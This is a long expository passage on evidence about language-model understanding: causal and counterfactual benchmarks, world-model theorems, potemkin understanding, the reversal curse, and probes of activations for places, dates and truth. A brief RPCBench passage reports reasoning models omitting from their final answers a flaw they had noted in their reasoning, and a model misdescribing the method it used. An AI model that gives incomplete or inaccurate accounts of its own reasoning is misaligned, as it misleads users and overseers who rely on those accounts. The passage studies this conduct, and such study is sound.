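The researchers reported that models performed strongly when they only had to run the code. This counts against a strict version of the causal parrots hypothesis, because the programs were new and no text stated their outputs. But strong models of 2025, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were 25–40% less accurate on the counterfactual version. The researchers traced most of the difficulty to the first step, inferring r. Some of the drop may come from an added demand, since several values of r can fit the same run and the scoring took all the resulting answers into account. Asking models for r alone would help show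 how much of the drop comes from this demand.

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which tested GPT-5 among other models, found a common failure at the last step instead. On symbolic problems, models often gave a stock answer rather than computing the outcome. In *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, errors increased with the complexity of the causal paths for every model except o1, a reasoning model. That exception suggests some failures come from too little working space, as with the long puzzles that earlier models couldn't finish.

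Training can also change the result. *Executable Counterfactuals* trained small models on programs with simple if-else rules. Models that imitated a stronger model's written reasoning improved on similar programs but got worse on unfamiliar ones. Models rewarded for correct answers reached 1.5 to 2 times their earlier accuracy on programs. They also improved on unfamiliar kinds of program, such as ones with loops, and on word problems with a hidden cost. These models had apparently learned something close to the general three-step method, which a pure parrot could not do.

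AI Accelerator Institute's *The causality test that humbled six AI agents* describes a newer benchmark that combines invented causes with realistic stories. Its designers draw a causal model at random, generate data from it and have a language model write a story around it, for example about farm subsidies and soil erosion. The agent has to work out the hidden causes from the data. Because the causes are invented, the agent can't recall a stored answer, even though the question describes a realistic situation rather than abstract symbols.

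### When success requires a model of the world

Tests can cover only a small share of the causal questions someone might ask. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead assumed that an agent succeeds very broadly and proved what it must then have learned.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To judge which patients are at risk, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms. They prove that if an agent decides optimally after every change in a certain broad class, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causes of whatever determines its success. This holds for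 almost all environments in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the situation. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with some unknown probability. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

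- press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times; or
- press the right button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times.

The robot has to choose a button before it starts pushing. A competent robot presses the right button when r is small and the left one when r is large. If it switches to the left button when r reaches 7, we can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, without looking inside the robot or watching the door. More pushes would narrow the range.

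The general result concerns the probability P that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. If P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.075 when n is 101. An agent that pursues only immediate results is an exception, because it can know which action is best without knowing how likely each result is.

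The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't randomise, sees everything in its environment, and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that good average performance on the relevant bets is enough.

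Nayebi also proves that even perfect knowledge of the effects of actions doesn't generally answer counterfactual questions. Suppose half of patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure one half and harm the other. The results for any group of patients would be the same in both cases, but the answer to whether a particular patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it would differ. So a system that succeeds at a broad range of goals may still be unable to answer questions at Pearl's third level.

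### What the theorems imply about language models

Ana and Ben's remaining question was whether a system could be broadly competent without an internal model. In the environments these theorems cover, a system can't be broadly competent without one, if having a model means only that someone could recover it from the system's choices. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where "understanding" means learning a causal model.

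The internal-model account also requires the system to *use* its model, and Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that it does. A variant of Block's lookup table that listed the best action for every situation and goal would win all the bets, and anyone could recover an accurate world model from it. A supporter of the competence account can therefore accept the theorem and regard the "model" as another description of the competence. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one.

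*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem in support of training language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular language model already has a world model. To apply it, someone would have to specify an environment and show that the model succeeds there across the required goals, and a high benchmark score isn't enough to show this. An agent that met the condition for one company's software would have to contain a model of that software, but not necessarily of medicine.

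The condition may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the recovered probabilities were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Failing the condition also doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model, because it might have a good one and plan badly. A language model doesn't fall under the exception for immediate results just because it writes one token at a time, since it can complete a task of many steps that way.

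*From Word to World* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Researchers trained language models to predict what would happen next in text-based environments. The models kept track of the situation over long sequences, but their reliability depended on how much of the relevant behaviour the training covered and how complex the environment was. Researchers could also try the bets on an ordinary language model by inventing a text game with random probabilities, letting the model play it for a while, and then offering it pairs of goals like the robot's. If the probabilities recovered from its choices were accurate, the causal parrots hypothesis could not explain that accuracy, because no text would have contained the probabilities. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it used those probabilities when it chose.

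## Testing whether a model's explanations match its use of a concept

Teachers rarely check everything a pupil should be able to do with a concept. A pupil who understands haiku can define the form, write one on any subject, and pick out the haiku from a pile of poems, but a teacher who hears a correct definition usually doesn't check the rest. This works because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, and each misunderstanding affects many answers. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and make the same mistake in every poem. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can choose a few questions that expose them.

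Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such exams may not work for language models. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set S of items for which the following holds:

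if f belongs to F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the correct interpretation of the concept, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers. But a model may be able to misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly and still get others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

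The argument is valid, but it doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. A poet who miscounts one syllable no longer matches f\* everywhere and so, strictly speaking, misunderstands haiku. All test-takers make some mistakes, so the important comparison is how often models and people fail to apply a concept after defining it correctly.

### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They then asked the models to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples.

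The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they got 28% of the classifications wrong (guessing would get 50% wrong) and failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it filled in a line of a poem that had to rhyme with "out", it ended the line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it said they don't.

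These failures could come from a stable but mistaken idea of the concept, like the pupil's 5-8-5 haiku, or from conflicting ideas. To find out which, the researchers asked models for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed them their own text in a separate query and asked whether it was an instance. A model with a stable misconception should still classify its wrong examples as instances. The table gives percentage error rates for four of the models.

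| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Contradicts its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent. That fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, almost never contradicted itself even though it failed more than half of the editing tasks. Its errors look more like stable misconceptions or trouble with the editing task itself.

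A more automatic procedure started from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. It also had to grade deliberately flawed answers, so that it could not pass by approving everything. The model's grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. In one case, Claude wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong.

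The researchers call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own errors. But the rate could also be too high, because if a model tries to write a flawed answer and accidentally writes a correct one, approving it counts as a misunderstanding of the concept.

### Objections and newer results

The most serious objection is that nobody gave people the same test. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes this point and adds that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they base this on looking through examples. The post also criticizes the use of 40 Reddit posts, labelled by behavioural scientists, to test concepts of bias. And it complains that the published rates make the errors look larger,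 because a rate of 1 stands for guessing. The percentages above undo this scaling. (The post halves the generation and editing rates too, although the researchers had doubled only the classification rate.)

The definitions were also too easy. The models got only about 13 of 224 wrong, which is too few to tell whether a model that defines a concept correctly is more likely to use it correctly. The researchers tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions correctly. This helped only modestly, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A student who is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time.

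The memorization and heuristics accounts both predict good definitions and poor use. The heuristics account also predicts self-contradiction, because the rules a model uses to write a poem may differ from the rules it uses to check one. The internal-model account predicts that a single representation guides both writing and checking, so self-contradiction is stronger evidence against that account than consistent error is. But GPT-4o may have represented rhyme correctly and failed to plan its line to end on the right word. The competence account doesn't predict how often these failures occur, but it implies that a model lacks part of the competence if it can't write an ABAB verse.

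In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) dispute the word "potemkin" because GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot its own error, so its apparent understanding was not just a façade. They suggest that explaining, doing and checking depend on separate mechanisms in a language model, which can fail to work together. They say that in people these abilities go together imperfectly, but well enough for a good explanation to be evidence of skill.

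Much of this disagreement is only about words, since both sides accept the transcripts and warn against inferring that a model can use a concept because it can explain it. But it is a factual question whether GPT-4o had a working mechanism for rhyme that another mechanism overrode when it wrote "soft", and we can't answer it from the transcript.

Newer models contradict themselves less. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts and scored their agreement with themselves on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.89 on examples they had meant to be valid and 0.67 on examples they had meant to be invalid. If chance agreement on these checks is one half, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself about 11% of the time across the two tests and Claude Opus 4.5 about 9%, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the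 earlier study. The comparison is rough because the concepts differ and each new figure rests on a few dozen items at most.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. On medical cases, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes kept the same wrong answer when the researchers reordered a question's options. A model can have a coherent but false picture of a disease, so researchers have to test accuracy as well as coherence.

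### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't reverse facts this way. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with thirty paraphrases of each that kept the description before the name. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts it had learned with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

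The researchers also tested for the effect with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents and asked for their celebrity child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because GPT-4's developer may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. However, base models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

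Models easily reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, which is evidence against treating the reversal curse as a failure to understand "is". Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the curse concerns how training stores facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments, attributing the failures to the left-to-right order of prediction rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations. People have a milder version of the problem when they learn foreign vocabulary in only one direction.

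Even so, the way a model stores facts matters for the internal-model account. A model with a single record of who composed what should be able to retrieve the composer from the work and the work from the composer. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined training methods that fix the reversal curse by hiding parts of a sentence and making the model fill them in. With ordinary training, accuracy on reversed facts stayed near zero, although most of the other facts appeared in both directions. When words were hidden, accuracy rose to between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and the data. It fell to zero whenever the training never required the model to predict the entity that answered the reversed question.

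The repaired models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were still far apart, as if the models had stored two separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for simple, linear links between the entries and compared the states for just 20 facts, so a more complicated link could exist. But their result shows why passing a reversal test is weak evidence that a model stores a fact and its reverse as a single record, since a model with two separate entries can also pass.

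### Generating, judging and explaining

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models may produce expert-level work without a matching ability to understand it, whereas people can usually recognise a good sonnet more easily than they can write one. The paper reports support for this hypothesis in both language and images, though the results varied by task.

Part of this gap comes from how researchers ask. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with their answers to direct questions about grammar. In the languages with the most training data, the gap between the two measures was 0.473 for a base model with 1 billion parameters and 0.070 for one with 27 billion. Answering direct questions places an extra demand on small models, of the kind Hu and Frank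 found.

Part of the gap between a model's answers and its judgements reflects preference rather than contradiction. A model asked to name a fruit will say "apple" far more often than "quince", yet it should judge both to be correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) corrects for such preferences and trains models so that their answers and judgements match more closely. This raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 points more than the best earlier method. If training can remove the gap this directly, the gap is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

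In other cases a model judges correctly but explains its judgement wrongly. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, gave models the drawing code for two diagrams, one of a working pulley system and one of the same parts scattered at random. Asked which had the greater mechanical advantage (the factor by which a pulley system multiplies a pull on the rope), the models picked the working system 84% of the time. But in their explanations they treated both systems as connected and counted the supporting ropes. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models had an internal model of the pulleys that they didn't use in their explanations.

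The question implied that both systems worked, so a person might have accepted that too. The models may also have noticed only that one diagram was a jumble. In a longer report, *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) replaced the jumble with systems that looked connected but passed no force to the weight, and the models did no better than guessing. In the first test, then, they had apparently detected disorder without tracing the force, which fits the heuristics account. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

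de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, looked for a similar split in debates. GPT-4 Turbo, working with a set of debating rules, argued with people about topics they had chosen, and 11% of them said it had changed their minds. Other models then assessed the transcripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 about the arguments, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6. The winner a model chose matched its own scores for the arguments 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people.

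de Wynter and Yuan infer that a model can debate convincingly without knowing what it is talking about. But the models that judged were not the ones that debated, so the study doesn't show that any single model could do one and not the other. It does provide one of the few measurements of human incoherence in this literature, since the people contradicted their own scores 27% of the time.

Reasoning models raise the same problem too, because readers often treat the written steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven such models on requests for recommendations that contained a faulty premise. In 27% of the cases where a model noted the fault in its written reasoning, it didn't mention the fault in its final answer. This needn't be a failure of understanding, since a shop assistant might also notice a customer's mistake and keep quiet. But someone who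 reads only the answer will underestimate what the model noticed. Reading the steps can also mislead, since a model may describe a method it didn't use, as one did when it said it had used the schoolbook method of addition.

### Humanity's First Exam

A model with a stable grasp of a concept should answer correctly every time, even when someone changes the names or the layout. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 easy questions in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants that require the same skill. In one family, the model has to name the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Under the strict score, a model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

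The last column of the table shows what the strict score would be if every try had the same, independent chance of error. It is the single-try score raised to the power of 16.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
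| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

Any test-taker who makes mistakes will show a gap between the first two columns. The models did better than they would have if their errors were independent, because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right only on some tries.

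Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family, it usually failed one question and answered the other three correctly every time. So these models rarely lacked a whole skill, but details that shouldn't matter could still cause errors. The heuristics account predicts this pattern, although poor visual perception would also produce much of it. Perceptual errors, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another, made up 73% of the wrong answers.

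Errors outside vision are more informative about concepts. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise. The models also failed 132 times at simple text procedures, and the smallest models accounted for 111 of these failures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

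The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, which is lower than the single-try score of every model in the table except GPT-6 Luna. That figure slightly overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people who tried them had solved. The researchers didn't give people the variants or repeated tries. If people's errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because people's errors may also be concentrated on particular questions.

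The human results support one premise of the potemkin argument. People did worst on logic and best on vision, whereas the models did worst on vision. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that people found harder tended to be easier for models. An examiner who relies on experience with people will therefore often look for a model's mistakes in the wrong places, though a different order of difficulty doesn't prove that models misunderstand concepts in ways people can't.

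## Reading a model's internal states

A transcript can't show whether GPT-4o had a working record of the rhyme scheme when it ended its line with "soft". Researchers who have a copy of a model can look for such a record in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama-2 model, passes 8,192 of these numbers from layer to layer for each token. Nobody can interpret lists that long by eye, so researchers train a much simpler program, called a probe, to read one particular fact from them.

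### How to train and test a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside the Llama-2 models:

1. They ran 39,585 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through a model and saved the activations at the last token of each name.
2. They set some of the names aside for testing.
3. With the remaining names, they searched for the weights that best turn activations into latitude and longitude. Each prediction is a weighted sum, such as latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂, where the a's are the activations. A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from memorizing its training names.
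4. They used the same weights to predict where the test places are, and compared the predictions with the real locations.

They repeated this for every layer. The probe sees only the activations, never the name, and training it doesn't change the language model. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (probe's squared error ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

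On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a location only if it carries information about that location and the system uses that information. Millière and Buckner call these the information condition and the use condition. A probe tests only the information condition. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that philosophers disagree about how reliable the link between a state and what it represents has to be. Fred Dretske required certainty, while others require only that the state make the fact more probable. Probes make mistakes, so they can only provide evidence that a state meets the weaker requirement.

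It must also be possible for a representation to be wrong. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do. When a bee causes it, we want to say the frog has mistaken the bee for a fly, not that the state means "fly or bee". Probes can help find such mistakes in a language model. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe for grammatical number reads "plural" from the activations. If it does, the model may have misrepresented the subject. If it reads "singular", the error probably arose later.

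### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark also probed for the locations of places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of newspaper headlines. With Llama-2-70B, R² was between 0.75 and 0.91 on five of the six collections and 0.36 on New York City. A more flexible probe did hardly any better, so the information was available in a simple form. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model where a place was before giving its name made little difference.

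Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the map might come from the probe's training rather than from the model. If a model records only which country a place is in, a probe can learn the position of each country from the training labels and put every French town in the middle of France. So they left whole countries out of the probes' training data. For each town, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the town's true location than it put the town itself, which is 50% on average for random guesses. For Llama-2-70B, the figure was 7% normally and 16% for countries left out of training. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a map in the model, since the model might record membership in larger regions as well as countries.

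Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the result requires a language model. Static word vectors, an older technique, give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places around the world and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, although no network had processed the names.

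Llama-2 did considerably better, scoring 0.88 to 0.91 on places. But the language models' advantage was mostly in finding the right country or century, and none of the methods ordered items well within one. Part of the advantage also came from knowing which Springfield or which Henry a name refers to. When Barenholtz used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles instead of words, they matched a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

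*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why word vectors contain a map. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of dates. The paper proves that this pattern makes word-vector models arrange places on a curved sheet and historical dates along a curve, and it finds the same shapes in larger models. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues recovered chronological and spatial order from the vectors that language models output for a text. They used a simple projection instead of a trained probe, so the order can't all come from a probe's training labels.

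Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world. These later results show that the two aren't clear alternatives, because the statistics themselves reflect the world. Two people who accept all the scores may disagree only about whether to call the result a map. Their disagreement would be factual if only one of them expected the model to use its map to make judgments that word associations don't support, such as which of two obscure villages in the same country is further north.

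### The search for a marker of truth

A probe for truth would be more useful than a probe for latitude, because it could reveal when a model produces a statement that its internal states represent as false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about several topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the probes did well on a topic left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b and then tested the probes on statements negated with the word "not".

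| Test statements | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on negations | After training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover probes at three late layers. Five of the six probes did worse than guessing on the negated statements. A probe would make such errors if it detected whether "the earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together, because they still belong together in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes still did poorly after training on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic (last column).

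Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) that uses no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, rewarding probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. Burns and colleagues had often reached over 80% accuracy, but Levinstein and Herrmann got only 50% to 57%. They found that their probes had mostly learned to recognize negation. At the last layer, the probes gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and statements with it 0.04, which meets both training criteria.

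More varied training pairs might prevent this particular shortcut, but the method has a deeper problem. For any statement x and any property P, the laws of probability guarantee that

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

So a probe for "true and commonly believed" is as coherent as a probe for "true". Labels don't fully solve the problem either, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also commonly believed. Well-known misconceptions would separate truth from common belief, but Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties that a probe could track instead of truth, such as being easy to verify online, and doubt that anyone can exclude them all.

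Later work was more successful with negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of four models on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe scored 1 if it ranked every true statement above every false one, 0.5 if it did no better than guessing, and 0 if it ranked them exactly backwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on ordinary statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well. The model seems to record in its early layers whether the parts of a sentence match and whether it contains a negation, and to combine the two later.

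This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, because they used late layers. Their model or training statements may be responsible. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe, though it counts any result better than chance as success. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes the test harder by also negating statements without using the word "not", for example turning "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" into "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon".

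Poulis and colleagues also found limits unrelated to negation. One of their harder statements was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes could separate true from false statements of this kind only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to counting and arithmetic. The heuristics account predicts this pattern. However, a probe can't find an answer the model never worked out, and these models had at most 9 billion parameters. The failures are evidence against a general marker of truth only for problems the model solves.

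### How a good score can mislead

A probe may itself solve the problem that researchers think the language model has solved. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that reads only the list of moves from a network trained on a board game, learns the rules during training and uses them to work out the board from the moves. Using simple probes makes this less likely. Researchers can also give each word an arbitrary label and see whether the probe learns those labels too. If it does, its success with the real labels means little. Even a linear probe with thousands of weights can memorize a good deal, so Gurnee and Tegmark also tried probes with a hundredth or a thousandth as many. These probes needed far fewer weights to get the order of places and dates roughly right than to give accurate coordinates.

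A probe may also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites studies in which probes reached high accuracy on networks with random weights. This can happen because a random network scrambles its input without necessarily destroying the information in it, and a probe can learn to undo some of the scrambling. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and comparing the accuracies.

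Finally, the input may reveal the answer. About a quarter of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places came with the name of a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a probe that finds "Iowa" in the activations can guess the location well. Removing the obvious word may not be enough. Researchers have reported that models' activations separate descriptions of pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", from descriptions of fear or sadness. Barenholtz's static vectors separated these descriptions too, scoring 0.85 to 0.88 where guessing scores 0.5. The vectors also identified emotions in stories that never named them, because stories about grief share vocabulary even without the word "grief".

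### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes a correction for this last problem. Let T be the quantity that the probe predicts, O a simple description of the input and I the whole input. The floor and the ceiling are the best R² that anyone could achieve from O and from I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] ÷ Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] ÷ Var(T)

Var(T) is how much T varies, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, once we know O. If knowing the spelling of a place's name removes 60% of the variation in location, the floor is 0.6. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the corrected score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

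share of headroom = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling matters because data can become less informative. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, a task whose floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. On data with more random error, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the headroom was 78% before and 82% after. The networks were still extracting most of the information in the data, so the lower R² did not mean they had lost track of the quantity.

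Garg estimated the floor for published probes of language models without using a language model. For place names, O was the number of times each sequence of two to four characters occurs in the name. Garg trained several kinds of predictor on these counts, using the same training and test names as Gurnee and Tegmark, and kept the best. Locating a city requires knowledge that isn't in the spelling of its name, so nobody can estimate the ceiling here, and Garg set it to 1.

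For the world's places, spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61, and the published probe on Llama-2-70B scored 0.91:

(0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 ÷ 0.39 = 0.77

The probe therefore recovered 77% of what spelling left unexplained. The table gives the results for all six collections.

| Collection | Floor | Score, 7B | Score, 70B | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
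| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

The claim about the world and the United States still holds, though spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the original scores. Gurnee and Tegmark had also suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but the claim doesn't hold for New York City, where the probe on the largest model barely beat a program that looks for borough names and street numbers. Songs, films and books originally scored about the same as historical figures, but they score higher after accounting for spelling because their titles contain few clues to their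 dates.

Garg measured how accurately the words and letter sequences of a statement predict whether it is true, as a floor for the probe results in Marks and Tegmark (2023). Wording was nearly useless on most of their collections but gave 97% to 99% accuracy on statements comparing two numbers, so probes trained and tested on those comparisons provide little evidence that the model represents truth. Training on one subject and testing on another provides stronger evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons were right about 97% of Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained only on the wording of the comparisons was right about 49%, so the probes closed 94% of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy.

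Probes remained unreliable on negated statements when their training included none. Probes trained on statements about cities correctly classified 75% of the negated versions with a 13-billion-parameter model, but only 37% with a 70-billion-parameter model. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training, their probes reached 96% and 99% on negated translations, a subject absent from the training, against a wording floor of 50%. This is the best evidence so far that the models have a marker of truth that works for more than one subject and for negated statements.

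Garg's correction most weakens the claim that a language model forms a picture of its user. As evidence for this claim, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Counting words and letter sequences in the conversations predicted the same attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was plain from the text. This leaves the probes so little room to improve on the counts that the share of it they capture means little. The model may still form a picture of its users, but showing this would require conversations that don't give the attributes away.

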